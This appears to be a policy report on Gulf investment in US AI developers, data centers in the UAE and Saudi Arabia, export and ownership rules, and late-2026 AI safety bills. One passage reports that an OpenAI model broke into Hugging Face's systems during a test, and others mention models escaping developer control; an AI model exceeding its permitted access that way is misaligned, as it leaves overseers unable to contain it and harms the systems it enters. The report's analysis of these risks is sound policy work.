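Chinese models could be harder to find than Huawei equipment. An engineer can identify a Huawei antenna by its label, but a model can pass through several companies that retrain and rename it, and the final customer may never learn where it came from. Composer 2's users almost didn't. A company can most easily record a model's origin when it adopts the model, while the engineers who chose it still work there. If the US government later decides that a particular model is unsafe, a company with these records could start replacing it the same day.

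## Do Gulf investments and data centers put American models under foreign influence?

Gulf investors own small parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and nothing public suggests that their shares let them direct any of the three. The region's data centers are a bigger worry because a government that hosts an American model can access the machines, give orders to the staff who maintain them, and cut off the power. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the main American safeguard since July 2026 has been a list of approved companies. Any security standards those companies have to meet are mostly unpublished.

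### What the funds own

The most active Gulf investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm founded in 2024 by the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the technology group G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, heads MGX and chairs G42. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes how MGX has backed all three developers even though they compete.

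| Investor | Developer | Known purchases | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May, bought more when the company went public in November | Not disclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026, after several earlier investments | Not disclosed |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 | Not disclosed |
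| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Not disclosed |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Put $3 billion into the January 2026 round | About 0.24 percent of the merged SpaceX and xAI |

Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the months of MGX's purchases, and Zawya gives those of the Qatari fund. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, called itself a "significant minority shareholder" after its purchase. EnterpriseAM relays Bloomberg's estimate that the stake is 0.24 percent, which is a large sum but a small share of a company worth $1.25 trillion.

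MGX probably owns a few percent of Anthropic. It said its stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on November 19, which is about 2 percent of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May. The stake is worth that gain plus whatever MGX paid for it.

A few percent of Anthropic brings even less of the vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the general vote through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the split as four directors for the trust and three for the general vote, and puts Amazon's and Google's nonvoting holdings at 28 percent of the stock between them. If MGX held 3 percent of the stock, all in voting shares, the calculation would go like this:

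1. Voting shares make up at most 72 percent of the stock, so MGX would hold about 4.2 percent of them.
2. Those shares have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so MGX would have about 2.1 percent of it.

Even an investor that bought every ordinary voting share could not elect a director without the founders or the trust. (Amazon's and Google's shares generally gain a vote if they are sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a Gulf fund could add to its votes by buying from them, but it would hit the same ceiling.)

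OpenAI has disclosed less. In June, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a full list of shareholders. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, which limits the power of any investor's vote. xAI's Gulf investors now hold shares in SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

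None of these funds is publicly known to have a board seat, a board observer or special access to technical information. But private companies often give large investors information rights by contract, and these rights rarely appear in funding announcements. In its announcement of Anthropic's May round, for example, the Singaporean state fund GIC (2026) listed MGX among the significant investors but did not disclose how much MGX paid or what it received besides shares.

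An investor can also have influence without any formal rights, because the company may want more money from it later. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company. He proposed accepting the money but refusing anything else the funds asked for. This was probably easier to promise before MGX had joined several funding rounds. Going public gives Anthropic other sources of capital, which should make it easier to refuse.

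### Has CFIUS looked at these stakes?

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none took place, since CFIUS keeps its cases confidential. If the funds got only shares and a small vote, CFIUS probably had no power to review the purchases. The filing requirement for government-backed investors starts at 25 percent of the votes, far more than any of these funds seems to have.

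The investor can also be hard to identify. Some accounts call MGX a sovereign wealth fund, while Senate Democrats describe it as a company that Sheikh Tahnoon owns and controls. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX raised its latest fund partly from outside investors, so some of the money behind an MGX stake may come from other countries.

Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the July rule giving the UAE its new export status also reduces certain mandatory CFIUS filings. One of the filing tests depends on export licensing, so even fewer Emirati investors now have to file.

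CFIUS may matter more for foreign purchases of data centers than for foreign purchases of shares in AI developers. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company that runs sites in the United States, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. A foreign owner of an American site could misuse its access to the machines, but the owner's government can't send police there, and an American court can enforce a mitigation agreement.

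### The planned data centers

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. At about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, five years of imports would use all of the campus's power.

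The Emirati company G42 is responsible for building the campus and will be its landlord, while American companies are supposed to operate most of the computing. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first large project there, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written in early 2025 by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS after a visit, reported that G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the country, and that the state telecommunications company e& owned the other 40 percent.

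HUMAIN and xAI plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN is also an investor in xAI and planned to deploy xAI's Grok model in the kingdom. The data center probably gives HUMAIN far more bargaining power than its 0.24 percent stake in SpaceX does. Public descriptions don't make clear which company would control access to the machines.

The chips have arrived under several kinds of permission.

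| Date | What the United States allowed | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Nvidia H100s for a site in the UAE that Microsoft operates | Strict security measures |
| September 2025 | More chips for Microsoft in the UAE, equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s | Updated safeguards, not published in full |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and HUMAIN | Security and reporting requirements, not published in full |
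| July 2026 | Chips without a license for approved recipients in the UAE | The recipient must be on BIS's list, and bans on certain uses and users still apply |

Even the 2025 allotments are large enough to train advanced models. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 35,000 GB300s could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in less than four days. In about six months, they could match the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. But they would use only about 70 megawatts, so HUMAIN would need several more licenses of that size to complete its project with xAI.

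An American developer's models can run in the Gulf even if the developer has not signed a contract with a Gulf company. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

### BIS's July 2026 rule

The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to a group of favored destinations. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its investments in the United States and its own export controls.

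For AI chips, though, the UAE did not get the treatment that favored countries normally get. A license is still necessary unless BIS has approved the recipient, a system that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls an entity-specific framework. The approved recipients are:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
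- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.

Anthropic isn't on the list. It could apply, or probably rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are on the list. Other companies can ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. MGX isn't on the list either, but BIS says it intends to review license applications involving MGX favorably.

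If G42 and Core42 haven't "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't specify what would qualify them as U.S. companies. G42 could conceivably register a new parent company in Delaware while keeping the same sheikh as chairman and its servers in Abu Dhabi.

No such rule covers Saudi Arabia, which is still on the missile technology list. xAI therefore needs a license to install chips in Riyadh that it can import into Abu Dhabi without one.

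### What a host government could do

A model's weights have to be in a server's memory while the model runs, so someone with physical access could try to steal them by removing a drive, attaching a device to the server or installing altered hardware. Encryption protects a stolen drive if the keys are kept in the United States. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the processor while a program runs, protects against some of the other attacks. But in October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 and connected to a server's memory could extract the keys that some of these systems rely on. American guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals are therefore still necessary.

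An operator can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the operator capped that server's connection at 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte weight file through it would take about 116 days. An intruder who controlled many servers could copy a different part of the file through each one at the same time, and an intruder who stole an unencrypted drive wouldn't need the network.

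The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center and were told that its security matched typical American commercial standards. They found no evidence against this, but doubted that such standards would be sufficient in either country as state attackers improve. A site in Virginia may be no better built, but in the Gulf the developer also has to worry about the host government, which controls the police, the intelligence services and building permits.

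Encryption does not protect a model from legal orders if the person who holds the keys must obey local courts. The UAE could order a local company to open a room, or tell a resident engineer to hand over a password and keep quiet about it. The best defense is to ensure that nobody in the country can comply, by keeping the keys and the administrators who control the model abroad and having local staff look after only the building and the cooling. Government agreements also help. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 came with binding assurances that the companies had worked out with both governments, although such assurances depend on the host government continuing to want American chips.

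A host government can also threaten to interrupt service, without stealing anything, by delaying a permit or cutting off electricity. A developer with plenty of spare capacity elsewhere could move its customers and ignore the threat. But if a tenth of its capacity were in one country, it might hesitate to refuse that country's government a favor, such as early access to a model or looser limits on surveillance work. Cryptography does not address this risk, so the developer has to keep copies of its weights at home, avoid depending on the site for its most important training runs, and pay for backup capacity.

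A wartime attack could also interrupt the data centers' operation. BIS praised the UAE for its help in Operation Epic Fury, mentioning the operation alongside joint U.S.-UAE work against Iran. A close military partner is easier to trust with chips, but its data centers are also more attractive targets in a war.

The United States can threaten the host too, because chips become outdated within a few years and Washington decides who gets the next ones. A host that abused its position would probably gain one model or one favor and lose its place in an industry it has spent tens of billions of dollars to enter. This is a good reason to expect ordinary restraint from Abu Dhabi, but it is less reassuring about covert theft, which Washington might never trace.

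### Did G42 break with China?

G42 says that in November 2023 it sold its investments in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor. It also told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including equipment from Huawei. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said of the United States and China, "We cannot work with both sides."

The hardware claim is fairly well supported, because Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment. The loss was smaller than the price suggests, since a G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost considerable value.

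The sale of the investments is more doubtful. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. G42 no longer owned the shares, but the man at the top had not changed. An ownership test that looked only at G42 would have recorded a clean break. (MGX has since become a part-owner of TikTok's American business alongside ByteDance, this time with Washington's approval.)

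Other Emirati companies made no comparable break. The telecommunications company e&, which reportedly owns part of Khazna, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered work on its data centers. Removing Huawei equipment from G42's own racks therefore reduces the risk less than it seems to, although Huawei equipment in a neighboring network doesn't give China access to an American model.

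### Leverage or leakage?

Supporters of the deals think the UAE could have aligned with either the United States or China. It wanted the best chips, only American companies could supply them in large numbers, and Washington used that to push out Chinese equipment. The results were visible by late 2024, before the Trump administration took office. CSIS supported Microsoft's projects on these grounds, but it advised caution about the UAE's wider ambitions and expected the country to keep hedging between the two powers.

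The related argument that China will supply the Gulf if America doesn't is weak for now. The preliminary agreement would have sent the UAE more than twice as many chips a year as BIS expected Huawei to make in 2025, and Chinese developers want Huawei's chips themselves. Huawei could not have filled the Abu Dhabi campus, though it could still equip a showcase project or sell networks and cameras.

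Critics worry most that China could use computing power in the Gulf remotely. Shipping racks of servers out of Abu Dhabi unnoticed would be hard, but a Chinese customer can log in from anywhere. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power should restrict the largest arrangements, since approval on the UAE list does not override controls on how chips are used. Enforcement would depend on records that G42 and other operators keep about their own customers.

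The Senate Democrats cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence under President Biden had linked G42 to technology that China used to improve its missiles. If the report is true, it suggests that at least one transfer got past whatever checks existed at the time, but it doesn't show that G42 behaves the same way now.

### The conflict of interest

The Senate Democrats' main charge concerns business deals with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for about half a billion dollars. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency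 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Two of G42's senior figures also joined World Liberty's board.

The report then lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip agreement and the November 2025 license for G42. World Liberty has denied any link between the investment and the chip decisions.

The list is weaker evidence than the facts about the payments. Three of the ten items (an arms sale, a dropped lawsuit and a pardon) have nothing to do with AI. Another, the end of the diffusion rule, helped dozens of countries. The move toward selling chips to the UAE also began under President Biden, whose administration approved the first large shipments to Microsoft's site and named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. The timing does not prove that anyone traded chips for money.

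But the payments would be a serious problem even if every decision were sound. BIS approves companies for the UAE list one at a time, on national security and foreign policy grounds that leave officials wide discretion. When the chairman of an approved company is also a business partner of the president's family, outsiders can't see the terms they would need to judge whether the approval was deserved.

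### Which conditions did more of the work?

Access to the chips depended mostly on a company's ownership and identity. G42 had to give up its Chinese investments and suppliers before it could buy them, and it now has to become an American company or reapply. The July list names the approved companies.

The earlier licenses relied more on technical and operating conditions. Microsoft's conditions concerned how it secured a particular site, and the November 2025 approvals required G42 and HUMAIN to meet security and reporting standards. The July rule moved away from such conditions for the UAE, because BIS attaches them to licenses and an approved company no longer needs a license for its chips. The two governments' agreement may impose equivalent security terms, but the rule itself sets no standard for guarding model weights, screening remote customers or reporting break-ins.

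Focusing on ownership is reasonable when foreign investors buy shares, and Anthropic's charter already does much of what CFIUS would want from a mitigation agreement. But ownership is the wrong focus for data centers. The Emirati government can enter a building in Abu Dhabi whether the company inside is from Abu Dhabi or Seattle, so approving Amazon or OpenAI by name does little to limit the host government's access.

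BIS has a chance to correct this when G42's approval expires in April 2027. It could make renewal depend on American control of the encryption keys, unannounced inspections, and regular reports on large remote customers. It could apply the same terms to the eight American companies. It could also bar the strongest unreleased models from the country until someone has shown that a site there can withstand an attack by a determined state.

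## Should the rules depend on the owner's nationality at all?

A dangerous model can do the same damage whoever owns its developer, so the basic duties to test and guard models should depend on capability. Ownership matters for the narrower question of whose orders the developer may have to follow. The Pentagon already considers both when it checks companies that do classified work. The AI bills before Congress in late 2026 mostly leave ownership out.

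### The case for looking only at the model

A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous if its owner's nationality changes. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing, and that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A developer from any country can do these things well or badly.

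Capability rules are also harder to avoid by changing who owns the company. Kestrel, the invented developer in an earlier example, could pass three ownership tests by selling 6 percent of its shares, but the sale would not change its model's capabilities.

The argument fails for TikTok because the government's case against the app did not depend on its recommendation system being unusually powerful. The Supreme Court accepted the government's concern that Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over data, and no test of the software could have revealed that risk.

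A duty to protect model weights has the same weakness. Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to keep out state hackers, and a developer with a Chinese parent company complies fully. The parent company can still ask for a copy of the weights, and the developer's managers may have to send it.

### The case for looking at the owner

Supporters of ownership tests base their case on owners' intent and on who can legally compel a developer to act. They argue that an American developer's managers answer to American courts, and that the Chinese government can't order them to cooperate with its intelligence services. Inspecting American developers as closely as a company with a Chinese state shareholder would, in this view, waste effort on firms the government has good reason to trust. Amodei partly agrees. He wants safety duties for American developers, but he also wants the United States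 to maintain export controls and keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

This argument fails for OpenAI, whose model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. No foreign owner was involved, and an ownership test would have classed OpenAI as trusted. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new language on containing models. Nvidia is another difficult case. In early December 2026, Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips sold to Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known that any were going to China, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If that is right, an American company may have helped China without meaning to.

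The argument about wasted effort is also weak for frontier labs. CFIUS needs some way to sort the hundreds of filings it handles each year, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier labs. Excluding the American ones would leave very few to inspect.

### How the Pentagon combines the two tests

A company that wants classified contracts has to pass a check for foreign ownership, control or influence, known as FOCI. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the check for the Pentagon and many other agencies. It works like this:

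1. The work triggers the rules. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company because a contract requires access to secrets. Every cleared company must then vet its staff and protect its rooms and computers, even if all its owners are American. (Edward Snowden worked for an American contractor.)

2. The company discloses its foreign ties. A standard form asks about foreign holders of 5 percent or more of any class of shares, foreign citizens in senior positions, foreign debts and contracts, and anyone abroad with power over the choice of directors. It also asks whether the company gets at least 5 percent of its revenue from one foreign source, or 30 percent from all of them together.

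3. DCSA assesses the risk. It considers how sensitive the secrets are, whether a foreign government is behind the owner, and that country's record of spying on the United States. A foreign owner's power counts even if the owner has never used it.

4. The company accepts restrictions. They get stricter as the foreign owner's power increases.

5. DCSA keeps checking. The company reports changes in its foreign ties, and under the stronger agreements it also files a yearly compliance report and controls visits and electronic messages between its staff and the owner's. If it breaks the terms, it can lose its clearance and with it the classified work.

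| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The directors formally acknowledge the stake and certify that the owner will not get access to secrets |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | The board adds at least one cleared American director with no ties to the owner |
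| Control of the company | Special security agreement | Independent American directors outnumber the owner's, and the most sensitive secrets may need separate approval |
| Control of the company, where DCSA wants more separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans vote the owner's shares and run the business |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner still receives the profits and keeps a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company, but it can't direct daily business. The special security agreement is a compromise for owners the government mostly trusts. The American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems has long worked under one.

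The revenue question on the FOCI form would have required Cerebras to report G42 as the source of most of its revenue, even after G42 switched to nonvoting shares. CFIUS could easily miss that information.

FOCI has a large limitation as a model for AI because a company can refuse the restrictions by giving up the government's business. A CFIUS mitigation agreement can impose similar terms without a government contract, but only when there is a foreign investment to review.

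### What a frontier developer would have to do

Congress would first have to pass a law that applies to frontier developers with no classified contracts. Losing a clearance would be a mild punishment for a company that sells mostly to private customers, so the law would need to impose fines or let the government halt work on a model.

The law would also have to define what it protects. The obvious choices are the weights of models above a capability threshold and the training methods that would help a rival most. Methods are harder to define than weights, and a vague definition could make ordinary conversation between researchers illegal.

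The existing ladder of measures suits foreign investors fairly well. A Gulf fund with a few percent of Anthropic's shares can't elect a director, so the company would probably need only a board resolution. The resolution would place almost no burden on Anthropic, and it would turn the company's private policy on what investors may see into a promise the government can enforce.

The disclosure form would need changes, though. Several funds belonging to the same government could each hold 4 percent and stay below the reporting line, so the form should add such stakes together. Officials would learn little from the 30 percent revenue question if a company sells to customers all over the world. Questions about single large customers and about landlords, including any government that hosts the developer's data centers, would be more useful.

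Foreign ownership of a listed developer's shares is a smaller problem than it seems, because thousands of foreign savers can hold shares without any of them being able to direct the company. The risk is that one government builds up a large stake through intermediaries. Airlines face a similar problem. Federal law requires Americans to hold at least 75 percent of the votes in a US airline, and several airlines' charters suspend the votes of foreign-held shares above the limit. A developer's charter could do the same for shares that a foreign government controls, with a much lower limit.

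Staffing would be the hardest part, because security clearances are, with rare exceptions, limited to American citizens. A frontier developer that followed that rule would lose many of its best people. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Google also does much of its frontier research in London. Researchers who had to leave would still know how to train models, and some would go to work for rivals.

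It would be better to restrict access by job than by nationality. Most researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to download its weights, so the developer could limit download access to a few dozen people, and the government could vet all of them, including the Americans. Dual control, which requires two people to approve any copy, would protect against a bribed American as well as a foreign engineer under pressure from home. It would also help a developer reach the higher security levels RAND has described, which a check on shareholders would not.

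### The proposals of late 2026

Three proposals in Congress and one from Amodei would put duties on frontier developers.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duties | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | Releasing an advanced model | Using a frontier model inside the company or releasing it | Releasing a model commercially, or using a much stronger one to build the next |
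| Power to block | Commerce can stop a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce can block a release and issue emergency orders | Government can block risky training |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company |
| Foreign ownership | July text covers "any entity" in US commerce | No separate rule announced | No separate rule announced | Keeps export controls on China |

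None of these is law. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it.

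Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration, which prefers light regulation, could also veto a bill.

The July FRONTIER Act has the clearest trigger, a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. By one estimate, two of the strongest Chinese models of 2025 used about a thirtieth of that amount in their main training stage. The definition ignores nationality, but its weakness is that a threshold that high would apply mainly to the companies with the most chips, nearly all of them American.

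The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers to meet government safety standards and make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards.

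Congress could add a FOCI-style rule to any of these bills. It would fit most easily into the SAFE AI Act, because government evaluators working inside a developer could also check who has access to the weights. As the proposals stand, a developer with a foreign parent could pass every safety test and still give the parent a copy of the weights, unless CFIUS or an export rule prevented it.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

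David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The worry is that large developers will support rules that they can easily afford but smaller rivals can't.

Critics could object to parts of a draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in the fall. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let developers pay the evaluators who judge their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

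The usual reply is that leaving companies alone gives them even more control over the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for independent monitors inside every company, so that the careful ones don't bear the cost alone. Both are right that companies can shape voluntary rules more easily. But mandatory rules can also favor large companies. The best protections against this are to exempt small developers and to prevent developers from controlling evaluators' pay.

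Nationality rules can also protect incumbents. An established developer with ample American capital would gain if a strict FOCI rule deterred foreign investors from backing its younger competitors. The lighter remedies for small stakes therefore matter for competition as well as security.

### Delay and weak agencies

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the next Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, which would help with an obvious danger but not with one that only careful testing would find.

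Safety rules can also delay developers. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Epoch AI estimated in January that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months. If American developers lost the full 60 to 90 days each time and Chinese developers never slowed down, the lead would be gone after three or four waits. That is a worst case, since other work would continue during the wait and Chinese developers partly depend on learning from American models. The risk of losing the lead also explains why Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips, which preserve a lead that he would partly use for safety.

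A power to block models is of little use if officials can't tell which ones to block. The Institute for Security and Technology says a proposal for CAISI to control releases would work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an online essay about the July bill, makes a similar complaint in its title.

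Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing staff. But the institute suggests that with so few frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. CAISI's 22-day assessment of a Chinese open-weight model earlier in the year supports this a little, but monitoring a developer throughout training would be a much bigger job. The government would also have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more.

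### How much power should officials have?

The strongest of these powers would let a few officials stop any frontier model in the country. The June letters to Anthropic showed how quickly the government can act against one company without publishing its reasons. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. When the rules are unpublished, a developer can't easily show that officials treated it unfairly.

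The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Anthropic's draft bill is more specific. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

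Such specific limits would make abuse harder, but they would also miss some risks from foreign ownership. If a foreign parent company were about to copy a developer's weights, that alone would not present any of those three dangers, so the government would have to rely on CFIUS or export law to stop it.

A FOCI rule would fill the gap but give officials more discretion, because "influence" is vague and FOCI includes power that nobody has used. A defense contractor that loses a dispute with DCSA loses some contracts, but a frontier developer could lose most of its business. Congress should therefore put the ownership thresholds in the statute, require written reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court that can see the classified evidence. Officials could still cut off a foreign owner's access to the weights during the appeal, since the developer can keep operating without the owner having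 access, and copied weights can't be recovered.
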